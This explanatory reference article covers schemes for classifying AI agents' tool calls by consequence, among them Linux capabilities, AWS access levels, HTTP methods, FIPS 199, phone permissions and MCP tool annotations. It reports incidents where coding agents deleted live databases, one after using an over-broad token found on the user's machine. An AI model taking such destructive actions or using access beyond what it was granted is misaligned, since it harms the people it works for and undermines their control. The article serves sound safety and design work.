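# Classifying AI agents' actions by their consequences, and whether any classification holds across environments

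## What does it mean to classify an action by its consequences?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a file system, an email account or a web browser, and has some freedom to choose its own steps. Most of what agents do is harmless, but some actions delete data, move money or reveal private information to a stranger, so the people who build and run agents sort actions by what they may cause. An action's impact class is the label a classification scheme gives it, such as "read-only", "reversible" or "high-risk". Companies use these classes to decide which actions an agent may take alone and which need a person's approval. Many schemes come from a single setting, such as a bank or a coding tool, and it is unclear whether their labels hold elsewhere.

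### Agents, tool calls and environments

There is no agreed definition of an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an AI that plans towards goals, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interacts with its environment under little or no human oversight. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent more simply as an AI system with tools that let it act. Anyone with the logs can count tool use, but they would have to judge what counts as little oversight.

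A tool is a function that the model can invoke, such as delete_file. A tool call is one use of a tool with particular arguments, such as delete_file with the argument "records/0417.txt". To make a call, the model writes the tool's name and arguments. The host, which is the application that runs the agent, executes the function and returns the result, and the model then picks its next step. Agents access many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting the two. The deployment environment is everything around the call: the systems and data, the people who rely on them, and the rules they work under.

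AI agents increasingly use tools that change things. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts 177,436 MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which modify something outside the agent. Action tools grew from 27% to 65% of use over that period, with use estimated from downloads. Irreversible actions still look rare. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its customers, Anthropic found that 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. A typical example was sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because a Claude model labelled each call from its context and did not separate live operations from test exercises.

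### Operation, state, harm and likelihood

An impact class can describe the operation performed, the change in state, the harm to someone, or the likelihood of that harm, and many schemes mix them. A deletion reported in April 2026 involved all four. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was working for PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, when it deleted the company's live database at Railway, a cloud host.

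The operation was a single web request, volumeDelete, with the identifier of a storage volume. The request carried a valid access token, and the host, Railway, ran it as it would a request from any script, according to the company's own account of the case (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

The volume disappeared and, as far as the customer, PocketOS, could see, so did its backups. PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The host, Railway, which keeps a further set of backups offsite, later recovered the database. Reversibility means how far, and by whom, the earlier state can be restored. In this case, Railway could restore it but PocketOS could not.

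Recovering PocketOS's data did not undo the harm that the deletion had already caused. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident monitor, records a 30-hour outage that disrupted PocketOS and its customers.

Likelihood is judged from the situation before the action. The agent had found a token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account. Railway also issues tokens limited to one project or one environment, and the same mistaken request would probably have failed with a suitably limited token. That would have made the deletion less likely, but just as severe if it had gone through.

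*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) models how an operation changes the environment's state. In simplified form, a tool command *a* produces an effect *e*, drawn at random from a distribution *E*(*a*), and the environment then moves from state *s* to a new state *s′* = *F*(*s*, *a*, *e*). The same command can therefore have different effects, and the same effect can lead to different states, depending on the starting state. The equation does not include harm, so somebody has to decide which states are bad, for whom, and how bad they are, which is their severity. NIST, the US standards agency, defines risk in *Framing Risk* (2023) as a function of the size of the harm and the likelihood that it occurs. The label "high-risk" is ambiguous because it can apply to both a frequent nuisance and a rare catastrophe.

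*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) mixes operations with consequences. Its twelve classes run from A1, reading data, to A12, creating other agents or handing them credentials. Most are named for operations, such as draft, submit, and communicate externally. A column rates how hard each is to undo, from "fully reversible" to "hard to reverse", but lists A12 as "amplifying", which isn't a degree of reversibility. The mixture is practical because a compliance officer can permit A5 (writing to internal records) and forbid A7 (contacting outsiders) without reading any messages. But A7 covers both a routine payment reminder and a leaked account history, even though their consequences differ.

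### The class of a tool and the class of a call

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) gives every tool a fixed risk level of low, medium or high, and withholds the riskier tools from the agent until the necessary authorisations are in place. Because the level is set before any call, it can determine which tools an agent sees, but it treats deleting a scratch file as no riskier than deleting a ledger. Stein's measure of stakes is even coarser. It matches a tool to an occupation and uses that occupation's results from a US labour survey on how much workers' decisions affect other people or their employer. This suits a study of where agents are spreading, but would be a poor guide to whether a particular payment should go through.

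Classifying each call separately lets the class depend on the call's arguments. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) also makes it depend on the environment and the principal, which is the person or program whose ability to recover is being judged. Each class describes one call that succeeds as requested, in a declared environment, for a given principal. The paper's browser tests show that arguments alone are not enough. Waghmare and Sufi entered unsaved drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own feature. Text in an ordinary box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich editor was lost in all three. *POLAR* (2026), a system that blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse, also takes account of the current state. It treats some actions as reversible only while a stated condition holds, and scores them zero once the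 condition fails.

The environment can also change while the call stays the same. Before the PocketOS case, a volumeDelete call sent through Railway's API took effect immediately, while the same deletion made from the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. On 1 May 2026, Railway announced the same 48-hour window for API deletions (Railway, 2026). The same request therefore needed a different label in May than in April.

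Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, point out that deleting an email may be right or wrong depending on its content, the user's goal and whether the account is for work. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) treats security as a relation between an action and its context. Both works address whether an action is legitimate rather than what it causes. An authorised deletion removes a file as thoroughly as a mistaken one, but authorisation changes the harm, because an owner who wanted the file gone has lost nothing.

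### What the classes are for

People use impact classes for several purposes, and the information they have differs for each. An administrator who grants permissions in advance can't see a call's arguments, so they have only the tool's class to go on. A host that pauses an agent for approval can inspect the whole call and the current state, but the outcome hasn't happened yet. In the default setup that Waghmare and Sufi evaluated, the host pauses every call unless the call changes nothing or the principal can restore the earlier state exactly. The host's ordinary rules apply to those exceptions.

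Developers can also use consequences in training by penalising side effects, which are changes an agent causes that its task did not require. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one version, which penalises the agent for making states unreachable. A formula that scores side effects, called an impact measure, has to run over far too many steps for a person to explain what each change meant.

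Incident grading comes last, once the outcome is known. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades completed actions by whether the environment provides a way to undo them, whether their effects reach beyond the user's own objects, and whether they give someone else lasting access or new powers. The top grade is for a sequence of two or more consequential actions of rising severity, such as copying data out and then deleting it, which a label on a single call can't express. If a colleague happens to restore a deleted file within a minute, the deletion deserves a low grade, even though it warranted a pause beforehand.

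### Four tests of a scheme

The question of whether a scheme generalises combines several questions. This reference separates them using four tests of its own, which are not an established standard.

Coverage means that every action an agent can take has a place in the scheme. A catch-all class makes this easy. Waghmare and Sufi, for example, put any call their classifier does not recognise into the most serious class. Agreement means that different raters, human or machine, choose the same class when given the same information, though that class may be wrong.

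A classification is stable if an action's label stays correct when the environment changes. Some schemes take the environment as an input, so their labels should change when the facts about it do. Those schemes are stable if the same rule still produces correct labels in a new environment.

A classification is useful if it leads to the right decision about whether to allow, pause, penalise or report a call. Under-classification assigns a milder class than the consequences deserve and allows damage, while over-classification assigns a more severe one, which wastes people's attention and blocks useful work. Usefulness must be tested separately because a useless scheme can easily pass all the other tests. A scheme with only one class, "dangerous", covers every action, produces perfect agreement and stays the same across environments, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do about a call.

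### One deletion in four places

Suppose an agent calls delete_file on "records/0417.txt" by mistake.

| Where the file is | Can the earlier state come back? | Harm from the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Private folder with snapshots | Yes, if the snapshot is recent | A few minutes of the owner's time |
| Shared drive that a colleague edits afterwards | Yes, but a crude restoration erases the colleague's work | Lost work, possibly the colleague's |
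| Hospital's records | Probably, from a backup, after a delay | Possibly a cancelled operation |
| Disposable test copy | Perhaps never | None, if it really is a test copy |

Every row has the same tool, argument and operation, and the same immediate result, which is that the file is no longer there.

The private folder comes closest to what most people mean by "reversible". Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state, a principal who can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen the changed state or acted on it. The first condition is easy to take for granted. If snapshots run nightly, a deletion at five in the afternoon loses that day's writing.

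On the shared drive, a deletion that is reversible at first can stop being reversible later. The colleague finds the file missing, writes a new version under the same name and adds to other files in the folder. Rolling the whole folder back to the snapshot now recovers the old file but destroys the new work. Waghmare and Sufi tested a similar case, with edits instead of deletions, on four variants of a text file. Restoring the whole snapshot erased the later writer's change every time. Restoring only if nobody had touched the file since kept the later work but left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, removed the mistake and kept the later writer's paragraph. When the agent and the later writer had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was. None of this is visible when the agent makes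 the call, because the colleague has not written anything yet.

Deleting the hospital's file may be the worst of the four deletions even if the file can be recovered. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), which explain EU privacy law, count even a temporary loss of access to personal data as a breach when a security incident causes it. In one of the guidelines' examples, a hospital temporarily loses access to patients' critical data and may have to cancel operations, which may put lives at risk. In another, a media company cannot send its newsletter for several hours, which is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Under the guidelines, the organisation should assess the likelihood and severity of such risks case by case. The harm from deleting "records/0417.txt" depends largely on whether a clinician needs that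 record before the backup arrives.

The test copy reverses this pattern, because the file may be gone for good and nobody minds. A scheme that ranks actions by reversibility alone would treat this deletion as more serious than the hospital's, and a scheme that ranks them by operation would put all four deletions in the same class. Either scheme might work well enough within one of these environments, but neither is stable across them.

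Even calling a deletion "harmless" depends on the file being in a test copy, and agents sometimes misjudge whether it is. Antipov's Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one; backups saved only part of the data. According to TechSpot, the PocketOS deletion also began as an error in staging, a copy of a live system used for testing. A disposable folder can also contain links to files that matter. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns links that make a folder in one location appear inside another, so that a deletion in the scratch folder can empty the real one.

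## What do permissions on computers and phones classify?

Operating systems were classifying programs' actions decades before AI agents existed. Most permission systems classify access, meaning which kinds of action a program may take on which resources. The person granting the permission has to work out the consequences. These systems also apply to agents, because a tool call usually runs with the rights of a user account, a cloud role or a phone app.

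### Files and the Linux kernel

On Linux and other Unix-like systems, every file has read, write and execute rights for its owner, its group and everyone else. A program with the read right can see the file's contents, one with the write right can change them, and one with the execute right can run the file. These labels work on any file in any organisation, which is part of why they have lasted. But they indicate very little about an action's consequences, because "write" covers both fixing a typo and emptying the file, and the effects of "execute" depend on what the program does.

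To delete a file, a program normally needs write and execute rights on the directory that lists it, rather than any right over the file itself, because deletion changes the directory. The program can therefore delete a file that it may not edit or even read. Making "records/0417.txt" read-only doesn't stop an agent from deleting it.

The superuser, or root, bypasses these checks. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's powers into units called capabilities, which Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* lists. CAP_SYS_BOOT lets a program restart the machine, CAP_CHOWN lets it change a file's owner, and CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE lets it bypass the read, write and execute checks. When a program attempts a privileged operation, the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks whether the thread making the attempt has the matching capability active. A program can therefore be allowed to set the clock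 without being allowed to read everyone's files.

Capabilities are meant to limit the damage a compromised program can do, but developers mostly use other criteria to sort operations into them. The manual advises developers adding a kernel feature to find an existing capability, or "silo", for it, for instance by checking which other features programs will always use with it. It discourages capabilities that fit only one feature, partly because the kernel has room for just 64.

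This advice helps explain why CAP_SYS_ADMIN is so broad. The manual calls it overloaded and "the new root". It lets a program change the computer's name, mount file systems, exceed the limit on open files, and insert characters into someone else's terminal as if they had typed them. Someone who grants it so that a program can mount a disk also grants the rest. Kernel developers have since created narrower capabilities for some of its functions, including CAP_PERFMON for performance monitoring and CAP_CHECKPOINT_RESTORE for saving and resuming processes. CAP_SYS_ADMIN still allows those functions, so the split helps only where administrators switch to the narrower capabilities.

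Some narrow-sounding capabilities are just as powerful. CAP_SETUID lets a program change which user it runs as, and CAP_SYS_MODULE lets it load code into the kernel. A program can use either one to gain nearly every other privilege. Predicting this kind of escalation is hard in general, and Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that no procedure can always determine whether a right will leak to someone who should not have it.

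Of the four tests, capabilities do best on agreement, because the kernel applies the same rule every time without anyone having to interpret it. They cover privileged operations well but other actions poorly. For example, an agent needs no capability to email a client list to a stranger. The labels are stable only as descriptions of access. CAP_SYS_BOOT always means permission to restart the machine, but restarting a spare laptop has different consequences from restarting a server in an intensive care unit.

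### Cloud permissions and the read that reveals a password

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud host, assigns an access level to each action in its services. AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* defines five:

| Access level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List | Finding out that a resource exists, without seeing its contents | ListBucket |
| Read | Seeing contents and attributes, without editing them | GetObject |
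| Tagging | Changing only the tags attached to a resource | TagRole |
| Write | Creating, deleting or modifying a resource | PutObject, DeleteBucket |
| Permissions management | Controlling access, except at the network level | PutBucketPolicy |

A bucket is a storage container and an object is a file in it. The levels make a long list of permissions easier to review, and having a separate level for permissions management is an improvement on having only read and write. An action that changes who has access can make many later actions possible, so AWS advises customers to restrict or monitor it.

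AWS's access levels reflect consequences least well for reads. GetSecretValue fetches a stored password or key from AWS Secrets Manager. AWS labels it Read, the same level as GetBucketLocation, which reports where a bucket is. A password can give an agent access to everything its owner may do, so this read can be more dangerous than most writes. The PocketOS deletion, for example, began when the agent read an access token.

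AWS offers a ready-made policy, AWSSecretsManagerClientReadOnlyAccess, that lets applications retrieve and decrypt secrets. AWS describes this access as read-only, which is accurate because retrieving a secret leaves it unchanged. But a person approving an agent's permissions in a hurry might well take "read-only" to mean "harmless".

Alestic's *AWS IAM "ReadOnlyAccess" Managed Policy Is Too Permissive (For Us)* (2015) describes how Campus Explorer, an Amazon customer, wanted its read-only roles to see which systems were running but not the sensitive data inside them. Amazon's general read-only policy allowed both. The post attributes this to a slightly different concept of "read-only" rather than to a mistake by Amazon. Labelling individual actions more carefully would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what the class should include.

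AWS's own labels don't always agree either. One AWS reference page labels BatchGetSecretValue, which retrieves and decrypts several secrets at once, as Read. Another labels it List, a level that is supposed to exclude contents. One page may be older, but an administrator who relied on that definition and allowed every List action could have exposed passwords. AWS gives other actions two labels. It lists DetachRolePolicy, which removes a set of permissions from a role, as both "Permissions management" and "Write", which is more informative than one label because both apply.

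The boundaries of the other levels can also mislead. Permissions management excludes network controls such as security groups, which are AWS's firewall rules, so an agent can open a private database to the whole internet without using that level. Tagging, which looks like the mildest kind of change, can give someone access at some companies because their access rules depend on tags.

Auditors have responded by regrouping the same actions according to what an attacker could do with them. Cloudsplaining's *Data Exfiltration*, part of the documentation for a tool that audits AWS permissions, classifies GetObject and GetSecretValue as ways to copy data out if the policy doesn't restrict them to particular resources. It also warns about actions that create or copy database snapshots. A snapshot makes a later deletion reversible, but it's also a complete copy of the data that someone could steal.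 Because the same action reduces one kind of harm and makes another more likely, it's unclear where it belongs in a single ranking from mild to severe.

Even the simplest class needs frequent updates. AWS's *ReadOnlyAccess*, the general policy that Campus Explorer found too broad, dates from February 2015 and had reached version 185 by May 2026. When AWS edits such a policy, the change applies to every role that uses it, so a "read-only" agent may become able to see more without its owner doing anything.

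The five levels cover AWS's actions well and are useful for reviewing permissions in bulk. They are a poor guide to whether an agent should make a particular call, because they don't depend on what the bucket or secret contains.

### Safe methods and the Google Web Accelerator

The web has a classification that refers directly to harm. Every request to a website uses a method, such as GET to fetch a page or POST to submit a form. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current standard (RFC 9110), defines a method as safe if it is "essentially read-only". The client neither requests nor expects any change on the server, and reasonable use should cause no harm, loss of property or unusual burden. GET and HEAD, which fetches a page's details without its contents, are safe, while POST, PUT and DELETE are not.

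The definition concerns what the client asks for, and the server may still do other things. Most servers log every request, and a server could crash if its log fills up. Following an advertisement's link usually charges the advertiser. Both requests are still safe under the standard, because the client didn't request those effects and can't be held accountable for them. Calling a request "safe" is therefore closer to assigning responsibility than to predicting what will happen. Software that fetches pages automatically can assume that GET is harmless, and the website's owner is responsible for making sure it is.

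A second property is idempotence. A method is idempotent if sending the same request several times is meant to have the same effect on the server as sending it once. DELETE is idempotent because deleting a file again changes nothing, and so is PUT, which replaces whatever is at an address. A program can use this property to decide whether to retry a request after a lost connection. If a payment goes through by POST but the confirmation never arrives, retrying without checking might charge the customer twice. An idempotent request can still be irreversible, as when DELETE permanently removes a file.

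Fielding explains that a client uses DELETE to ask the server to remove the link between an address and what is currently there. The server may erase the underlying data or keep it. The same method could therefore wipe one company's records and move another's to a recoverable archive, and the client can't tell which from the method name.

On a Wednesday in May 2005, Google released a test version of its Web Accelerator, which made browsing feel faster by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. Hicks (2005) reports in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* that by Friday the software company 37signals had traced deleted accounts in two of its products, Basecamp and Backpack, to the accelerator. Following a link is supposed to be "safe", but these products used ordinary links for actions such as deletion, and the accelerator followed them. A programmer at another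 company told Hicks that his webmail kept logging him out, apparently because the accelerator was fetching the sign-out link.

37signals had added pop-up boxes to its delete links that asked users whether they were sure. *Google Web Accelerator* (Jason, 2005), 37signals' warning to other web designers, described the tool as in effect clicking every link on the page. Gruber (2005) quoted the warning as also saying that the accelerator ignored the pop-ups. Each pop-up was a script in the page, meant for a person with a mouse, and a program that fetched the link's address directly never triggered it. An agent that calls a service's programming interface can bypass a warning on the service's website in the same way.

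Google's accelerator had its own crude classifier. Marissa Mayer, then in charge of Google's consumer web products, told Hicks that it skipped links containing a question mark, assuming that links with functions such as deletion would usually have one. She acknowledged that the assumption might be wrong. Jason Fried, 37signals' president, conceded that deletion should technically have used a button instead of a link, but argued that Google had to deal with the web as people had actually built it.

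Both had a defensible position under the rules of the time. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, pointed out that the standard then in force said only that GET "SHOULD NOT" take actions other than retrieval, which formally allows exceptions. Under the stricter 2022 standard, if an address such as "page?do=delete" performs an unsafe action, the owner must disable that action for requests that use a safe method. But the client still can't check that the owner has done so.

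The labels can also be too severe. POST is not classed as a safe method, yet many websites use it for searches whose terms are too long or complex to fit in an address. Software can't assume that these requests are harmless, even though they only read data. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the body that maintains the web's protocols, proposed a method for such searches that is explicitly safe and idempotent, so that programs can retry them automatically. http.dev's *HTTP Methods* lists it as a published standard, RFC 10008. A new method was needed because POST is also used to make changes, and relabelling it would have marked those changes as safe.

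HTTP methods do well on coverage, since every request has one. They also do well on agreement about the official labels, which IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014) lists as yes or no for each method. They are stable across websites only where the owners follow the standard. They are useful for the narrow purpose of deciding which requests a program can send in advance or repeat. For an agent deciding whether to delete something, "unsafe" is correct but not very informative, because editing a comment and closing an account are both unsafe.

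### Rating harm in place of access

NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, rates the harm that could result if information or a computer system were compromised. US federal agencies must use it, except for classified information and national security systems, and other organisations may use it too. It separates three kinds of loss: loss of confidentiality (unauthorised disclosure), loss of integrity (unauthorised modification or destruction) and loss of availability (disruption of access or use).

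Each kind of loss gets one of three impact levels. A low impact is a limited adverse effect on the organisation's operations, its assets or individuals. A moderate impact is a serious adverse effect, and a high impact is a severe or catastrophic one. For example, the impact is low if the organisation can still perform its main functions, but noticeably less well. It is high if the organisation can no longer perform some of those functions, or if people die as a result.

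The rating for a type of information is a set of three levels, one per kind of loss. A system takes the highest level found among the types of information it holds. If *L*(*t*, *k*) is the level for information type *t* and kind of loss *k*, then the system's level is

*L*(system, *k*) = max over *t* of *L*(*t*, *k*).

NIST illustrates this with a power plant supplying a large military installation. The control system's sensor data is rated "not applicable" for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability, while its administrative information is rated low on all three. Taking the highest rating in each category makes the system low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because a breach might also reveal how the system works.

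Keeping the three losses separate solves a problem that AWS's levels do not. Reading a password threatens confidentiality, and deleting a public web page threatens integrity and availability, so neither has to be ranked as worse than the other. The database snapshot also fits, because it protects against one kind of loss and increases the risk of another.

The scheme is less suited to individual actions. Suppose an agent deletes an old meeting agenda from the power plant's control system. The agenda is administrative information with a low rating, but the system is rated high. A host that paused every call on a high-rated system would interrupt a lot of harmless work. The highest-value rule makes sense for deciding how well to protect a whole system, since an intruder might reach anything in it, but it rates many actions within the system too high.

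FIPS 199 also leaves out likelihood. It rates the impact of a loss once it has occurred, and organisations are supposed to combine that rating with information about threats and weaknesses to judge the risk. NIST's companion guide, Special Publication 800-60, says the assessment is generally independent of measures that soften the consequences, so a good backup doesn't normally lower the rating. This keeps a database's rating from changing whenever its backups do, but nobody can tell from the rating whether a particular deletion is reversible. For instance, Railway's 48-hour recovery window would not normally have changed the data's rating.

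The companion guide is the clearest example in ordinary computing of a general scheme that people adjust to its setting. An agency first identifies the types of information it holds and looks up a provisional level for each. It then reviews those levels, considering its organisation, environment and mission, and how it uses the information and shares data. It changes the levels where necessary and records its reasons before rating the whole system.

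In the guide's examples, the labels on the same information can change over time. Information about a contract may have moderate confidentiality while the contract is running and low confidentiality once it is complete. A policy document may start at moderate for both confidentiality and integrity, drop to low confidentiality when the policy takes effect, and end at low for both when nobody uses the policy any more. A short loss of availability usually has limited effects, but according to the guide, if the information is time-critical, serious harm may come before anyone restores access, as in the hospital example.

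People may not apply the levels consistently. FIPS 199 explains a "limited" effect as minor damage, a "serious" one as significant damage and a "severe" one as major damage, which mostly replaces one adjective with another. It deliberately sets no fixed amounts because the levels depend on the organisation, and a loss that would ruin a village clinic might barely affect a national ministry. But two raters in the same clinic could also disagree. In the second volume of the guide, which contains the recommended levels, NIST acknowledged that its reasons for them came from several sources and would need several rounds of revision to become consistent.

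The revision has been slow. An early draft of the next edition, NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), proposed a new list of information types but left out the provisional levels. In April 2026, NIST's *Federal Cybersecurity and Privacy Professionals Forum* (2026) announced the second volume of the existing edition as a newly released dataset, which suggests that agencies still rely on it.

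FIPS 199 does better on coverage and stability than any of the access schemes, because an agency can rate a new type of information with the same three questions and is expected to change its answers when the setting changes. It does worse on agreement and speed. An agency can spend weeks deciding how sensitive its payroll data is, but a host can't hold a review before every tool call. The host could instead look up a rating that people have already given to the data a call would touch.

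### Android and iOS

Phone systems combine both approaches. Android's permissions name resources and functions, such as contacts, the camera or text messages, and each has a protection level that reflects risk. Android grants normal permissions, such as making the phone vibrate, automatically when the user installs an app. The user has to agree to dangerous permissions, such as reading contacts, because they expose private data or give control that could harm the user. Android grants signature permissions only to apps signed with the same developer certificate as the app or system component that defined the permission, so this level depends on who is asking and doesn't indicate how harmful the action would be.

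Internet access is a normal permission, because nearly every app needs it. An app that has permission to read contacts can therefore upload them without another prompt. The harm comes from using the two permissions together, so neither one describes it.

Early versions of Android showed a list of permissions at installation, and the user had to accept all of them or not install the app. *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app, and that only 3% of those surveyed online could answer all three questions about what permissions meant. Since Android 6.0, released in 2015, apps have asked for the permissions Android classifies as "dangerous" while running, usually when they first need them. Later versions added choices such as allowing access only once.

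On Apple's iOS, an app asks for access to data such as contacts or photos when it first tries to use them, and its developer has to supply a sentence explaining why. iOS also uses entitlements, which are rights written into an app's digital signature that let it use particular services. Apple has to approve some entitlements, such as the right to sound critical alerts on a silenced phone, before the user sees anything.

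Android and iOS sometimes treat the same consequence differently. An Android app with the right permission can send text messages by itself, while an ordinary iOS app can only prepare a message for the user to send. Apple's design doesn't need to classify messages by how serious they are, because the user sees each one before it goes out. But requiring the user to send each message would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to handle messages on its own.

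Neither company's choice of warnings obviously matched what users minded most. Felt, Egelman and Wagner, in *I've Got 99 Problems, But Vibration Ain't One* (2012), surveyed 3,115 smartphone users about 99 risks arising from 54 phone privileges, and ranked the risks by how upset users said they would be if an app did each thing. Permanently disabling the phone and running up charges on premium-rate numbers ranked near the top, and vibrating the phone near the bottom. The researchers then asked 41 users to discuss the risks in their own words. People found the lowest-ranked risks merely annoying, but might seek legal or financial redress for the highest.

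The survey covered almost twice as many risks as privileges, because one privilege can lead to several outcomes. An app that can change contacts might add one or delete them all. The ranking is a better guide to severity than the permission names, but it measures how upset people expect to be. Someone who has never lost their contacts may misjudge how much it would matter, and the survey couldn't account for what a particular person keeps on their phone.

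Context also changes what people will accept. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera and colleagues gave 36 people phones with a modified version of Android that recorded when apps used protected resources. Over a week the phones produced 27 million records, and about three quarters of the requests came from apps the participant could not see at the time. In later interviews, at least 80% of participants said they would have blocked at least one request, and overall participants wanted to block more than a third. Users may welcome an app using their location to draw a map but object to another checking it in the background, even though both apps hold the same permission.

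There are too many requests to ask the user every time. In a later study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera and colleagues followed 131 people and trained a classifier to predict their decisions from the context and their earlier choices. It was right 96.8% of the time and made about a quarter as many errors as asking only on first use. This is strong evidence that context improves permission decisions, but weaker evidence about consequences, because the classifier learned what users would allow, and users may allow something harmful without realising it.

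### Agents that operate other apps

An agent that taps buttons in other apps can bypass most of these distinctions. On Android, it can do this through an accessibility service, a feature built for tools such as screen readers. Once the user turns the service on in settings, the agent can read the screen, tap, and swipe. It doesn't need its own permission to send texts, because it can press "Send" in an app that already has that permission. Like CAP_SYS_ADMIN, this one grant covers actions with very different consequences, so some researchers classify phone-screen actions by the effect of each tap.

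Android 16, released in 2025, introduced AppFunctions, a more structured way for apps to offer specific actions, such as creating a note, to an assistant. When AppFunctions was introduced, Android reserved the permission to run other apps' functions for privileged system apps. The permission controls which agents can act, and AppFunctions lets the host inspect a named function and its arguments instead of a tap at some point on the screen. But the same permission covers creating a note and placing an order.

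iOS doesn't let an ordinary app tap buttons in another app. Developers can instead use a framework called App Intents to offer actions to Siri and to Shortcuts, Apple's tool for automating tasks. They can require the user to unlock the phone before an action runs, or have the action ask for confirmation. Those settings can follow the consequences closely, because the developer knows what the action does. They can also vary from one app to the next, since each developer decides separately whether deleting something deserves a question.

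## How do agent frameworks label tools?

Some labels on agents' tools describe what a tool does as well as what it can access, which most permission systems don't try to do. A developer can mark a tool as "destructive" or rate it as high-risk. But one label usually covers every call to the tool. In MCP, the tool's own developer also chooses the label, much as each iOS developer decides which App Intents need confirmation.

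### The four hints in MCP

An agent gets its tools through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers one or more tools. The server sends the host a list with each tool's name, description and accepted arguments. Since March 2025, developers have also been able to attach tool annotations to each entry, four of which describe how the tool behaves. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the MCP blog, explains what each of the four means and what a host could do with it.

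| Annotation | What it describes | Default | What a host could do if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Whether the tool leaves its environment unmodified | No | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | Whether its changes can destroy something, as opposed to only adding | Yes | Show a warning |
| idempotentHint | Whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | No | Retry after a failure |
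| openWorldHint | Whether it deals with outside entities, as opposed to a closed set | Yes | Check the output for untrusted content |

A developer would normally mark a local delete_file tool as destructive and idempotent, like HTTP's DELETE method, but not as read-only or open-world. The destructive hint doesn't apply to read-only tools.

The defaults are deliberately cautious. If a developer supplies no annotations, the host should assume that the tool can modify things, destroy them, cause trouble when repeated and reach the outside world. Missing annotations therefore lead hosts to overestimate a tool's consequences rather than underestimate them. This works only if hosts apply the defaults, and Hungerford and colleagues report that some do so more strictly than others. Many servers have no annotations at all. Even MCP's own demonstration server didn't have annotations on all 18 of its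 tools until 2026, when a change called *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations* completed the set.

MCP also defines "destructive" narrowly, by contrasting it with "additive". Sending an email adds a message to someone's inbox and destroys nothing, so a developer could defensibly mark send_email as non-destructive. The same reasoning would cover posting a customer's address online or buying a non-refundable ticket. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of how MCP servers and hosts handle approval, uses a broader definition. Under its guide for raters, a tool is destructive if a call deletes, overwrites, sends, publishes, pays, or runs arbitrary commands, so two careful raters using the different definitions could label the same email tool differently.

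Another problem with the open-world hint is that "external" might mean anything outside the company's network or anything beyond the machine the server runs on. A tool that searches a company wiki is arguably closed-world on the first reading and open-world on the second. Hungerford and colleagues call this the hint most sensitive to deployment context, and advise treating whatever a tool considers external as a possible source of untrusted content. That rule is safe for handling output, but the label could still mean different things in different companies.

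### Why the annotations are only hints

A developer can mark an MCP tool as read-only even if its code deletes files. The specification therefore requires hosts to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for Java developers, adds that hosts should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

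Before adopting the hints, MCP's designers argued about whether they would be useful if hosts couldn't trust them. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it, but wondered what hosts would do with it otherwise. Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the tool's display name. They compromised by calling all the annotations hints and letting each host decide how much weight to give them.

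How far the labels can be trusted therefore depends on who runs the server. A company that runs its own server can reasonably let tools labeled "read-only" run without a prompt, but someone who has installed a stranger's server can't. According to Hungerford and colleagues, most hosts treat any server the user has installed as trusted and make no further distinction.

When a server is untrusted, its "destructive" labels are more useful than its "read-only" labels, because a dishonest developer has an obvious reason to mark a dangerous tool as read-only but little reason to mark a harmless one as destructive. A host could therefore accept "destructive" from any server and "read-only" only from servers it trusts. If it ignores an untrusted "read-only" label, MCP's defaults lead it to treat the tool as potentially destructive.

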